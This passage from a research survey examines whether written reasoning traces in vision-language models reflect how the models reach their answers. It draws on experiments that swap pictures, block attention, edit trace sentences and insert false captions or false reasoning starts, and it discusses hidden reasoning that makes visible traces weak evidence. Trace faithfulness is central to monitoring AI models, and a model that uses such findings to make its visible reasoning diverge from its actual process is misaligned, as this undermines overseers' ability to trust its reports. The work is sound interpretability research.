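A planted cue can reveal what a trace leaves out, but not whether the model needed the trace. The simplest way to test this is to ask the same questions with and without written reasoning. If accuracy changes, the text or the process of producing it affected some of the answers. If accuracy stays the same, the trace may still have mattered, because it can correct some answers and make as many others wrong.

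Accuracy may change because the model based its answer on what it wrote, or because it used the extra steps for internal work that the words don't describe. The added text may also affect the answer in some trivial way, such as by making option A more likely. A trace is good evidence about the answer only if the model used its content, so researchers have to rule out the other explanations.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

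In an early test on Spatial-MM, a 2024 benchmark of spatial questions about pictures, asking models for a chain of thought did not improve their answers to questions that involve several spatial relations.

In the later tests by Kancheti and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 62.7% when the prompt did not ask for reasoning and 59.7% when it did. They made the same comparison for seven other open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. All eight lost accuracy when asked to reason, by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. With the reasoning prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 84% to 76% on the three-dimensional questions in CV-Bench, but gained almost two points on another benchmark of three-dimensional relations.

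Training models to reason did not solve the problem. Seven of the eight reasoning models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored lower than the original model did without a trace. That comparison mixes the effect of the training with the effect of writing a trace. When Kancheti and colleagues ran each reasoning model with and without its reasoning prompt, six did slightly better without it, by less than two points. GThinker did 23 points worse without it, because it still attempted to reason and produced malformed text. This is a weakness in the method, since removing the request for reasoning did not always prevent a model from reasoning.

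Losses like these don't occur on every kind of task. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, gave 14 ordinary models 12 kinds of task, once with instructions to answer directly and once with instructions to reason first. These were the clearest average changes:

| Task | Change with a trace (%) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Comparing several pictures | +4.9 |
| Science | +2.9 |
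| General knowledge prompted by a picture | −3.3 |
| Locating a described object | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

Writing a trace seems to help when the hard part is reasoning from facts already read off the picture, and to hurt when the hard part is reading the picture. When a question involved several pictures, the models tended to describe each one in the trace and then reason from the descriptions. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues broke mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions, and models scored about 20 points lower on those that required the picture than on those that required only text.

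A question about depth or position can involve both kinds of difficulty. Jin and colleagues do not list spatial reasoning among the clear gains or the clear losses. Their spatial test also differs from questions like the one about the mug and the kettle. In one example, the task is to count the objects northwest of a shop called Yeti Yogurt on a labeled map.

### Pictures in which the cues disagree

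It is hard to tell from ordinary photographs why a trace changes an answer, because several depth cues usually point to the same answer. When a mug stands in front of a kettle, for example, it covers part of the kettle, sits lower in the frame and may look larger. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, separated these cues by drawing scenes with two overlapping shapes and asking which one was in front.

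The study covers 15 open-weight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters and six commercial ones. Zhang ran most of the tests on seven ordinary open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. To get a direct answer from an open-weight model, Zhang put "Answer: (" right after the question and recorded which of two option letters had the higher probability. To get an answer with a trace, Zhang had the model write up to 512 tokens after "Let's think step by step." and then read off the answer in the same way. The direct procedure prevents the model from writing out any reasoning before it answers, which Kancheti and colleagues could not guarantee.

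Three sets of drawn scenes matter most:

| Set | Questions | What the cues show |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Depth | 431 | The front shape is always larger, so size and overlap agree. |
| Occlusion twins | 800 | The front shape is never larger. |
| Cue-balanced set | 1,600 | Size and height each favor the right answer half the time. |

The last two sets consist of twin pictures, which differ only in the spatial fact being tested. If a circle covers part of a square in one picture, the square covers part of the circle in its twin, so the right answer flips. In the cue-balanced set, a model that always picks the larger or the lower shape gets 50%. Only the overlap is a reliable cue. Where the two outlines meet, the front shape's outline continues and the other one stops.

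When answering directly, some models relied heavily on a shortcut, naming the lower shape as closer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did this on 96% of the cue-balanced questions and got only 53% right, although it scored 85% on depth in CV-Bench's photographs. Three of the other six small models followed the same rule at least 85% of the time. Molmo-7B-D and Qwen3-VL-8B used the overlap and got 88% and 79% right, and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B got 96% right.

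### Length, format and forgetting

Zhang first checked whether traces change answers just by adding text. The test replaced the trace with neutral sentences about the history of paper, such as "Early writers recorded ideas on bark, cloth, clay and animal skin," keeping the total length the same. These tests used 2,850 questions, about two thirds on photographs from CV-Bench and the rest on drawn shapes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

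| Model | Direct answer | After a trace | After neutral text | After neutral text in a separate turn | After a trace, with picture and question repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.3 | 71.5 | 77.8 | 79.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9 | 82.1 | 76.6 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.6 | 84.5 | 87.0 | 88.7 | 86.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.4 | 67.2 | 70.7 | 74.1 | 68.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 74.5 | 72.8 | 72.6 | 74.4 | – |
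| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 91.6 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 92.8 | 91.4 | – | 92.8 | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.3 | 85.8 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 86.5 |

Neutral text alone lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by more than nine points, over twice the drop from its own trace. This loss came from the format. When the answer followed the neutral text within the same message, the model's preference between the option letters shifted. Zhang removed this effect by ending the message after the neutral text and requesting the answer in a new turn. Every model then scored within 2.3 points of its direct accuracy. Ending the message after a real trace changed accuracy by less than half a point, so the format doesn't explain the losses from traces.

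Another possibility is that the model draws less on the visual tokens as the text gets longer. Jin and colleagues found signs of this in long traces. The models' attention moved from the picture to their own text, and they wrote fewer remarks about rechecking the picture. Zhang tested the idea by showing the picture again after the trace, which recovered at most 0.8 points. Repeating the question as well recovered at most 1.5 points.

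This test does not rule out that a model lost track of the picture while writing and wrote something false, because the picture returns only after the trace is finished. The results with neutral text make this less likely, since the models could still answer from the picture after the same amount of unrelated text. But the ordinary models' traces averaged only about 50 to 220 tokens, so the result may not hold for reasoning that runs to several pages.

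Length, format and forgetting are mostly ruled out, so the content of the traces is the best remaining explanation for the lost accuracy. However, the harm is less uniform across models than the table suggests. Six of the eight models lost more accuracy than chance would explain, but much of that loss came from the drawn scenes in which the front shape is always larger. Without those scenes, three models clearly lost accuracy and one clearly gained.

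### What writing does to the visual cues

To see why the content matters, Zhang measured how strongly each cue influenced the direct answer, the relation written in the trace, and the final answer. The effect of a cue is the percentage of cases in which the model puts a shape in front when the cue favors that shape, minus the percentage when the cue favors the other shape. An effect of 100 means the model always follows the cue. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, read the traces without the pictures and identified the last relation written before the conclusion.

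These are the effects for five models on the cue-balanced questions where the trace stated a relation:

| Model | Height: direct answer | Height: written relation | Height: final answer | Overlap: direct answer | Overlap: written relation | Overlap: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.6 | 44.2 | 44.2 | 6.3 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.2 | −4.6 | 16.1 | 28.0 | 53.8 | 41.2 |
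| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.0 | −19.4 | −16.2 | 56.5 | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 14.6 | 0.5 | 9.1 | 75.5 | 86.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0 | −12.4 | −12.2 | 92.7 | 81.2 | 81.1 |

Writing a trace reduced reliance on the "lower is closer" rule in all 13 open-weight models given this test. InternVL3-8B relied on the rule heavily when it answered directly, but the relations it wrote in its traces hardly depended on height and depended on overlap almost twice as much as its direct answers did.

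Some models also made less use of overlap, a useful cue, when they wrote a trace. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the effect of overlap fell by about 12 points, and the whole drop had already occurred in the written relation. In Molmo-7B-D, overlap had a larger effect on the written relations than on the direct answers, but that effect fell by 35 points between the relation and the final answer. Both models became less accurate, but only Qwen3-VL-32B did so because its descriptions were worse.

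Zhang doesn't establish why writing has this effect, but wording may be part of the reason. In English, "on top" can refer to height or to overlap. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote that one shape was "on top", the phrase referred to the upper shape 89% of the time. A model that answers directly doesn't have to use an ambiguous phrase. This could explain why the effect of height became negative in Qwen3-VL-8B, which now favored the upper shape.

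A trace can therefore cite different evidence from what the model used to answer directly. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B chooses a shape because of its height when answering directly, but writes about overlap when asked to reason, the trace doesn't explain the direct answer. It may still describe how the model reached the answer it gave after reasoning.

### How correct answers turn into wrong ones

On the three sets of drawn scenes, the seven small models answered correctly without a trace but incorrectly with one in 3,014 cases, and the reverse in 2,502. Together these cases make up about 28% of all the questions put to the models. Comparing average accuracy would miss most of these changes, because it fell by only 2.6 points overall.

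Zhang sorted the lost answers by the last relation in the trace, leaving out the conclusion.

| Model | Lost answers | False relation (%) | True relation, wrongly applied (%) | No relation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 470 | 66 | 7 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 365 | 64 | 22 | 15 |
| InternVL3-8B | 449 | 52 | 23 | 25 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 539 | 38 | 28 | 34 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 541 | 23 | 61 | 16 |
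| Qwen3-VL-8B | 473 | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 177 | 83 | 6 | 11 |
| All seven | 3,014 | 57 | 24 | 20 |

Most of the false relations were errors about overlap, and about 70% of them matched what the question suggested. For one pair of twin pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote both times that the hexagon in the question was on top and answered yes both times. It got both pictures right when it answered without a trace.

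The other common error can occur even when the trace describes the picture correctly. Suppose the trace correctly places shape F in front of shape K, and the question is "Is K behind F?" The answer should be yes, but the model may answer no. This is a converse question, which asks about the same relation from the other object's side. After writing a true relation, the models answered 29.5% of converse questions incorrectly, compared with 2.4% of questions that repeated the relation in the same form. The error rate on converse questions was 52% for Phi-3.5-Vision and 47% for InternVL3-8B.

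A reader can catch this second error without seeing the picture. In 696 of the 717 cases where a true relation led to a wrong answer, the trace's conclusion already stated the wrong answer, so the text contradicted itself. A false relation is harder to notice because the text is often coherent, and the reader has to compare it with the picture to find the error.

It is doubtful that several of the models in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* saw the scene correctly before they wrote about it, despite what the title suggests. On the cue-balanced set, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's direct answers were barely better than chance, and it was mostly right when the lower shape happened to be in front. A wrong answer after a written trace therefore doesn't mean that the model had first perceived the overlap accurately.

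The evidence from Qwen3-VL-32B is much stronger. It answered 96% of the cue-balanced questions correctly without a trace, so it could clearly use the overlap. With a trace, it got 150 of those correctly answered questions wrong. In 145 of these cases, the model stated a relation in its trace, and every one was false. Probes of its internal states would be needed to tell whether the correct relation was still present inside the model as it wrote the false one.

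### Accounting for the change in accuracy

Two quantities determine how much a trace helps or hurts: how accurate the written relation is, and what happens between that relation and the answer. Zhang separates them with some simple bookkeeping. Take only the questions with two possible answers where the trace states a relation, and let

- $D$ be the accuracy of the direct answers,
- $W$ be the share of written relations that are true,
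- $a_T$ be how often the final answer agrees with the written relation when the relation is true,
- $a_F$ be how often it agrees when the relation is false.

A final answer is right if it follows a true relation or departs from a false one. Accuracy with a trace, $C$, is therefore

$$C = W a_T + (1-W)(1-a_F).$$

Subtracting $D$ and rearranging gives

$$C - D = \underbrace{(W-D)}_{x} + \underbrace{(1-W)(1-a_F) - W(1-a_T)}_{A}.$$

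$x$ is the accuracy of the written relation minus the accuracy of the direct answer. $A$ is the change in accuracy from the written relation to the final answer. It is positive if the model more often gives a correct answer after writing a false relation than a wrong answer after writing a true one. If the final answer always follows the written relation, $A$ is zero, and the trace helps exactly when its relations are more accurate than the direct answers.

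Molmo-7B-D's results show why the separation is useful. The model wrote a relation for 1,410 of the 1,600 cue-balanced questions, and 1,312 of those relations (93.0%) were true. Its direct answers to the same questions were right 88.1% of the time. The descriptions were therefore more accurate than the direct answers, with $x$ at +5.0 points before rounding.

The answers then went wrong. Molmo-7B-D's final answer agreed with a true relation only 79.2% of the time, which turned about 273 true relations into wrong answers. It disagreed with a false relation 28.6% of the time, which turned about 28 false relations into right answers. The difference is 245 answers out of 1,410, so

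$$A = \frac{28 - 273}{1410} = -17.4 \text{ points},$$

and accuracy on these questions changed by $5.0 - 17.4 = -12.4$ points. The other 190 questions, for which the trace stated no relation, fared even worse, and the total loss on the set was 13.1 points.

Other models lose or gain in different places. The last column of the next table covers all questions in the set, including those without a written relation, so it can differ slightly from $x + A$.

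| Model and set | Direct accuracy, $D$ (%) | True relations, $W$ (%) | $x$ | $A$ | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, cue-balanced | 64.5 | 76.9 | +12.4 | −6.3 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, cue-balanced | 78.8 | 79.6 | +0.8 | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Synthetic Depth | 83.0 | 61.5 | −21.5 | +0.7 | −20.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, cue-balanced | 96.3 | 90.6 | −5.7 | −0.1 | −6.0 |

InternVL3-8B would have gained more if it had correctly applied the relations it wrote. The same trace prompt hardly affected Qwen3-VL-8B on one set but lowered its score by 20 points on the other, where the front shape was always larger and the model could use that cue when answering directly. Two reasoning models, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, gained 5.7 and 8.2 points on the cue-balanced set because their written relations were more accurate than their direct answers. Writing a trace therefore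 hurts many open-weight models but not all, and neither size nor training to reason determines which ones.

The equation is true by definition, so its fit to the data is not evidence about causes. As with any trace, the written relation and the answer may agree only because both came from the same impression of the picture. Zhang also warns that plotting $x$ against the change in accuracy exaggerates their connection, since both are calculated by subtracting direct accuracy. The correlation was 0.93, but randomly shuffling the written-relation scores still gave 0.72. To show that the text controls the answer, an experimenter has to edit the trace, or keep it fixed and swap the picture.

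### From drawn shapes to photographs

On photographs, most of the change in accuracy comes from $x$. Zhang compared seven ordinary models on depth questions from two benchmarks, CV-Bench and BLINK, which gave 13 usable model-benchmark pairs. In 11 of them, the written relations were less accurate than the direct answers. Answers given after a written relation nearly always followed it. Assuming that the change in accuracy equals $x$ gave an average error of 1.3 points.

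Phi-3.5-Vision is the extreme case. Its accuracy on CV-Bench's depth questions fell from 76% to 53%, and only 54% of its written relations were true. Stronger models lost less. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 95% to 92%, and InternVL3-8B gained slightly.

Zhang calls this a prediction, but nobody could make it in advance for a new set of questions, because calculating $x$ requires the traces, the right answers and a judge to extract the relations. Anyone who has the traces could check the final answers directly. The result is useful for locating the problem. For photographs, improving the written description should matter more than improving the step from description to answer.

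The losses don't extend to every spatial question. On a broader collection of 767 questions, mostly about photographs, traces changed the seven models' accuracy by −3.1 to +1.3 points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. These results combine opposite effects, since traces lowered accuracy by about seven points on BLINK's depth questions and raised it by almost nine on questions about which object is higher in the real scene.

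### Commercial models and hidden reasoning

The six commercial models in Zhang's study did not show the same harm. Five of them answered at least 99% of the ordinary occlusion twins correctly, with or without a visible trace, which left little room for a difference. Zhang therefore made harder pictures with thin overlaps, low contrast, blur and extra shapes. The last column shows how often a model wrote a false relation on a question it had answered correctly without a visible trace.

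| Model | Without a visible trace (%) | With a visible trace (%) | False relation after a correct direct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.7 | 96.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3 | 93.2 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.4 | 78.8 | 7.9 |
| HY4 | 69.2 | 70.9 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61.0 | 59.4 | 19.1 |

The weaker models still wrote many false relations, but about as many other answers improved. For all six models, the final answer always matched the written relation, so $A$ was zero. The models had no trouble with converse questions.

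But at the default settings, the models produced hidden reasoning on 52% to 100% of the questions they were supposed to answer directly, depending on the model and the set. In those cases, the comparison is between hidden reasoning alone and hidden reasoning followed by visible text. If a model has already settled the question in hidden reasoning, the visible trace may only be a write-up of the result. That would produce both the unchanged accuracy and the perfect agreement, even if the visible text had no influence on the answer.

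Hidden reasoning cannot always be turned off. Claude Opus 5.5 still reasoned on 90% of the hard questions at the lowest setting it accepted. Qwen3.8-Max could be run without it, and distinguished the two depth orders better with no reasoning at all than with hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better with hidden reasoning. Both differences were small and only just distinguishable from chance.

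The same problem affects the GPT models that Kancheti and colleagues tested. Asking for reasoning changed their average scores by at most 1.2 points, and GPT-5 went from 69.7% to 69.0%. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that short traces protect these models, because GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote about 3,600. But GPT-5-mini also does hidden reasoning, so the 350 characters are probably only part of what it produced.

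The cleanest evidence comes from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the cue-balanced set, where Zhang switched off hidden reasoning in both conditions. Accuracy rose from 89.5% without a visible trace to 90.7% with one. Molmo-7B-D had almost the same direct accuracy on this set but lost 13 points when it wrote a trace. At least one commercial model can therefore write out its reasoning without losing accuracy, even with hidden reasoning switched off.

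## Editing the trace or swapping the picture after it is written

Researchers change either the trace's text or the picture just before the model answers, and keep the other the same, to test whether a false sentence in the trace causes the wrong answer that follows it. These experiments are the most direct tests of causal faithfulness.

### Finding the sentence where the answer changes

Zhang first looked for where traces go wrong by stopping each trace after every sentence, asking the model for its answer and recording the probability of the correct option. Lanham and colleagues cut off text-only traces in a similar way. Zhang defines the commit sentence as the first one after which the probability of the correct option stays below 0.5 for the rest of the trace. In one trace from Qwen3-VL-8B, this probability fell from 0.85 to 0.00 at the commit sentence.

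Zhang applied this to traces that turned a correct direct answer into a wrong one. The commit sentence is by definition where the probability of the correct answer falls and never recovers, so a graph aligned on it must show a lasting drop. The probability two or three sentences earlier is more informative. It still averaged 0.73, which suggests that most models did not drift gradually toward the wrong answer.

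The definition also leaves open what a commit sentence is about. In the seven small models, 69% to 89% of commit sentences stated a spatial relation, 10 to 32 percentage points more than their position in the trace would predict. Zhang then had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra look at the pictures and judge whether each sentence was true. For comparison, the two models also judged sentences about relations from similar positions in traces that stayed correct.

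| Models and pictures | Commit sentences that contradict the picture (%) | Comparison sentences that do (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven small models, Synthetic Depth | 88.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, cue-balanced set | 91.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, cue-balanced set | 98.4 | 1.9 |

Molmo-7B-D is the exception. Only 37% of its commit sentences on the cue-balanced set were false, because it usually went wrong when drawing its conclusion. In a small human check on the judges, Zhang labeled a sample of sentences and agreed with the judges on 23 of the 24 that both sides could classify.

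Traces that end in wrong answers are bound to contain more false sentences than those that end in right ones, so the gap in the table is expected. More usefully, the model's preferred answer usually changes at a single false sentence about the relation, and a trace can contain an earlier false sentence that doesn't change it. This timing suggests that the commit sentence matters, but the model could have stopped tracking the relation correctly first and written the sentence as a result.

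### The same words with a different picture

In the main test, Zhang saved each model's own trace, removed the conclusion, and asked for the answer twice, once with the original picture and once with its twin. The image effect measures how much the answer depends on the picture. If $a$ is the right answer for the original picture, then

$$\text{image effect} = P(a \mid \text{original picture}) - P(a \mid \text{twin picture}),$$

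in percentage points.

Suppose a square covers part of a circle, and the trace describes the square as in front. In the twin picture, the circle is in front. A model that relies on the picture will answer "square" for the original and "circle" for the twin, an effect of 100. A model that relies on the text will answer "square" both times, an effect of 0.

The table shows the results for 800 questions about overlapping shapes. For the last column, Zhang used a stricter rule that also removed conclusions from the middle of sentences, such as clauses beginning with "so" or "which means".

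| Model | Image effect, direct answer | Image effect, own trace fixed | Image effect, stricter removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.0 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.8 | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 26.8 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.5 | 8.9 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.3 | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 13.3 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.8 | 0.1 | 24.2 |

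The results for the two Qwen2.5-VL models mean little, because their direct answers hardly depended on the overlap. The results for Molmo-7B-D and the two Qwen3-VL models are more informative, because these models did use the overlap when they answered directly. Once they had written a trace, the picture made little difference to their answers.

Under the first rule, the effect for Qwen3-VL-32B was 0.1 points, which would mean that the model ignored the image completely. The effect rose to 24.2 points when Zhang applied the stricter rule and removed the remaining conclusions. Some of the model's apparent reliance on the description was therefore reliance on a conclusion that the first rule had missed. The effect is still far below the 93 points for the model's direct answers.

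Zhang repeated the test on photographs, first using a set of 151 with questions about left and right. Mirroring a photograph reverses the correct answer but leaves the scene looking natural, as long as it contains no readable text. Across the seven small models, the average image effect was 69.6 points when the models answered directly and 3.4 points when the trace was fixed.

For the second set, Zhang pasted two objects cut from photographs onto a natural background so that they overlapped, then made a twin by pasting them in the opposite order. The average effect fell from 20.5 points to 3.0, or to 5.5 with stricter removal of conclusions. The drop is smaller because the task was hard. Without a trace, the models answered only 64% of the questions correctly, so their answers didn't follow the overlap closely.

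A model that follows its own reasoning is not malfunctioning, and readers who hope to learn from a trace would want the answer to depend on it. Users also don't normally change a picture halfway through a reply. But the mirrored photographs also provided evidence that doesn't rely on a swap. In 125 cases, a model's trace stated a false relation about the original photograph. The model still had that photograph as input when it answered, but it never overrode the false statement.

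### How quickly the picture loses its influence

The picture's influence fades over several sentences. Zhang swapped pictures at different points in traces that led to correct answers, which avoids selecting for errors.

| Point at which the picture changes | Image effect, Qwen3-VL-8B | Image effect, Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first true relation | 47.1 | 70.8 |
| Just after it | 26.9 | 32.6 |
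| Two sentences later | 7.8 | 9.6 |

These traces are short, but *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that reason at greater length. The researchers swapped the picture after the model had written some of its reasoning, then prompted it to look again. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the worse the models did, and models trained to reason declined most sharply. The prompts resembled remarks that such models often make on their own, like "let me take a second look at the image". A remark like this in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the model used the picture again.

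Studies that swap the picture differ in what they hold fixed. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, the model processes the whole context again with the new picture, so only the words carry over. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) replaces the model's stored internal record of the picture but keeps its record of the text, which the model computed while it had the original picture. If the answer stays the same after this second kind of swap, the cause could be the words or information about the old picture that remains in the record of the text.

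The second method also needs a check that the replacement itself does no damage. The researchers replaced the record of a picture with a new record of the same picture, and the model's output was identical in all 59 trials. They also swapped in a picture in which the color of an object irrelevant to the question had changed.

### Rewriting the first spatial claim

Picture swaps show that the picture has little influence after the model has written a trace. To test the influence of the words, Zhang edited the first sentence that stated which of two shapes was in front, replacing it with either a neutral sentence or the true relation. The model then continued writing from that point. The table gives accuracy in percent.

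| Model | Direct answer | Own trace | First claim made neutral | First claim made true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69.4 | 54.4 | 57.9 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 95.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.6 | 67.0 | 65.0 | 97.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.1 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 100.0 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 91.2 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.1 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 98.4 |

Removing the claim made almost no difference, but the models went on to make new errors at about the same rate. The result therefore doesn't show that the claim didn't matter, because deleting a sentence is a poor test of its influence when the model can write it again.

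Inserting the true relation raised accuracy well above that of direct answers in five of the six models. This is not a practical remedy, because someone has to know the true relation first. It also nearly gives the model the answer, since the question is about that relation. Still, the result shows that a sentence can determine the answer while the picture stays the same.

The clearest case is Qwen3-VL-32B, for which Zhang also inserted false claims. On this test's cue-balanced questions about which shape was in front, the model answered 96.4% correctly without a trace and 99.2% with a true first claim. A false first claim reversed most of its answers, lowering accuracy to 17.6%.

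The edited claim affects the answer through the sentences that follow it. Zhang also corrected the first claim in complete traces that had led to wrong answers, without letting the model rewrite the rest. Accuracy on those questions was then between 0% and 16.5%, presumably because the later sentences still supported the wrong answer. Finding one true sentence in such a trace therefore doesn't show that the answer followed from it.

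Molmo-7B-D was less accurate with a true first claim than with no trace. Given the true claim "F is in front of K", it answered correctly 99% of the time when the question repeated the claim, but only 17% of the time when the question was "Is K behind F?" The text influenced the answer here too, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Blocking the picture or the words

Attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes a new one. With an open-weight model, a researcher can block attention to chosen tokens and see whether the answer changes.

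When the small models answered questions about overlapping shapes directly, blocking the picture from all the text after it changed 27% to 54% of their answers. When their own traces were included with the conclusions removed, the same block changed only 2% to 9%. Zhang then left the picture available and blocked the trace from the last written relation onward at the moment the model answered, which changed 10% to 24% of the answers. In each of the seven models, blocking this text changed 1.9 to 11 times as many answers as blocking the picture with the trace in place.

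These results support the findings from the picture swaps, but most answers stayed the same under both blocks. In those cases, an earlier sentence may have stated the same relation, or the model may have used one of the backup routes that Barez and colleagues discuss. Blocking attention also puts a model in a condition that did not occur in its training, so some of the changed answers could have changed because of general disruption.

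In another test, Zhang added a conclusion to each trace, naming either the right option or the wrong one. Four of the seven small models mostly copied whichever option the conclusion named. The other three, InternVL3-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, often rejected a wrong conclusion, but they seem to have compared it mainly with the rest of the trace. They accepted the wrong conclusion more often than the right one when the trace had led to a wrong answer.

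On questions about left and right, InternVL3-8B gave the option named in the added conclusion 87 percentage points more often when that option was right than when it was wrong. With the picture blocked, the difference was 37 points. A model can therefore use the picture to reject a wrong conclusion, even if it seldom uses the picture to reject a false description.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) proposes a repair based on the idea that the picture may still support a different answer from the trace. Its method leaves the trace unchanged and shifts attention from the text to selected parts of the picture when the model gives its final answer. This can help only if the model can still extract the right relation from the picture.

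### Commercial models with their own text held fixed

Researchers cannot block attention inside a commercial model, but they can give it back its earlier reply and ask for a final answer. Zhang did this with six models, using 150 questions from the hard set and 150 from the cue-balanced set. Each model received its own visible reasoning without the conclusion, along with either the original picture or the twin. Zhang ran each model at the lowest reasoning setting it accepted.

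| Model | Hidden reasoning on the twin pictures, hard set | Image effect with a new trace for each picture, hard set | Image effect with text fixed, hard set | Image effect with text fixed, cue-balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Every time | 72.7 | 74.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 145 of 150 times | 90.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not reported | 95.3 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Switched off | 58.0 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
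| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Switched off | 21.3 | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| HY4 | Switched off, with some exceptions | 44.0 | 4.1 | 10.7 |

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new picture even though it contradicted their own text. Claude pointed out the correction in 8% of its replies to the twins in the hard set and 33% in the cue-balanced set. The other three models followed their text, much like the open-weight models. Removing more of their conclusions raised their effects on the cue-balanced set to between 21 and 25 points, still far below the effects when they wrote a new trace.

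However, the three models that followed their text were also the three that Zhang ran with hidden reasoning off. The others may have followed the picture because they could reason about it again before answering. GPT-6 Astra's results are inconclusive. In five pairs from the hard set, it used no hidden reasoning and gave the same answer to both pictures. In 59 pairs from the cue-balanced set, it also used none but followed the picture every time. The model chose when to reason, so these pairs may be unusual in other ways. A better test would run a single model, such as Qwen3.8-Max, with reasoning on and off at this step.

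Users are clearly better off when the model follows the picture over conflicting text, but this makes its written reasoning weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. Claude's image effect on the hard set was 74.0 both with its text fixed and when it answered directly, so the text apparently had little influence on the answer once it conflicted with the picture. The experiment can't show how much the text matters when it agrees with the picture.

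### Noticing a change and correcting a mistake

A model that follows a changed picture will not necessarily correct its own mistakes. In 17 of the 150 hard cases, Claude's text was already wrong about the original picture. If Claude wrote that the circle was in front when the square was, the swap made its sentence true, because the circle is in front in the twin.

If Claude had corrected its mistakes, it would have answered "square" for the original and "circle" for the twin, an image effect of +100. If it had followed its text, it would have answered "circle" both times, an effect of 0. The actual effect was −52.9, because Claude gave the equivalent of "square" more often for the twin than for the original, by a net nine cases out of 17. It tended to keep its sentence when the sentence was false and reject it when it was true.

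The most likely explanation is that Claude misread the overlap in both pictures. Each time, it compared its text with its reading of the picture, and in the twin it saw a conflict that wasn't there. When the text was true of the original picture, the image effect was +90.2. Looking again helps when the text no longer matches the picture, but not when the model repeats the same misreading.

### False captions and false starts

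Zhang mostly studied text that the models had written themselves. Zhao and colleagues, whose work on misleading captions came up earlier, also tested what happens when someone else writes the start of the trace. They used five open-weight reasoning models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. A question might ask whether a lamp is above a table. In one condition, they put a false caption before the question, stating that the lamp was not above the table. In another, they started the model's reasoning with the same false claim and had the model continue from there.

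Both kinds of false text lowered accuracy substantially on five spatial benchmarks. The content of the text was responsible, since adding the empty caption "This is an image." changed little, while true captions and true openings raised accuracy. Adding a phrase that expressed doubt, such as "But I could be wrong," recovered some of the accuracy lost to false text. But such phrases also reduced the benefit of true text, so the models seem to have responded to the expression of doubt without reliably checking the claim against the picture.

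The effects also appeared when there were no options to choose from. Zhao and colleagues asked models to draw a box around a described object, and added a false statement about which side of the picture it was on. They measured how much each model's box overlapped with the correct one. These are the relative losses for four of the models:

| Model | Loss of overlap with a false caption (%) | Loss with a false start to the reasoning (%) |
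|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker | 6 | 22 |
| SpaceR | 39 | 80 |
| Vision-R1 | 13 | 11 |
| Video-R1 | 52 | 19 |

False reasoning was not always worse than a false caption. Some of the damage had little to do with the model following the false statement. When its reasoning was given a false start, SpaceR's box lost most of its overlap but moved in the suggested direction in only 45% of cases. The inserted text may have disrupted the model's ability to produce a sensible box.

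### When the trace and the answer disagree

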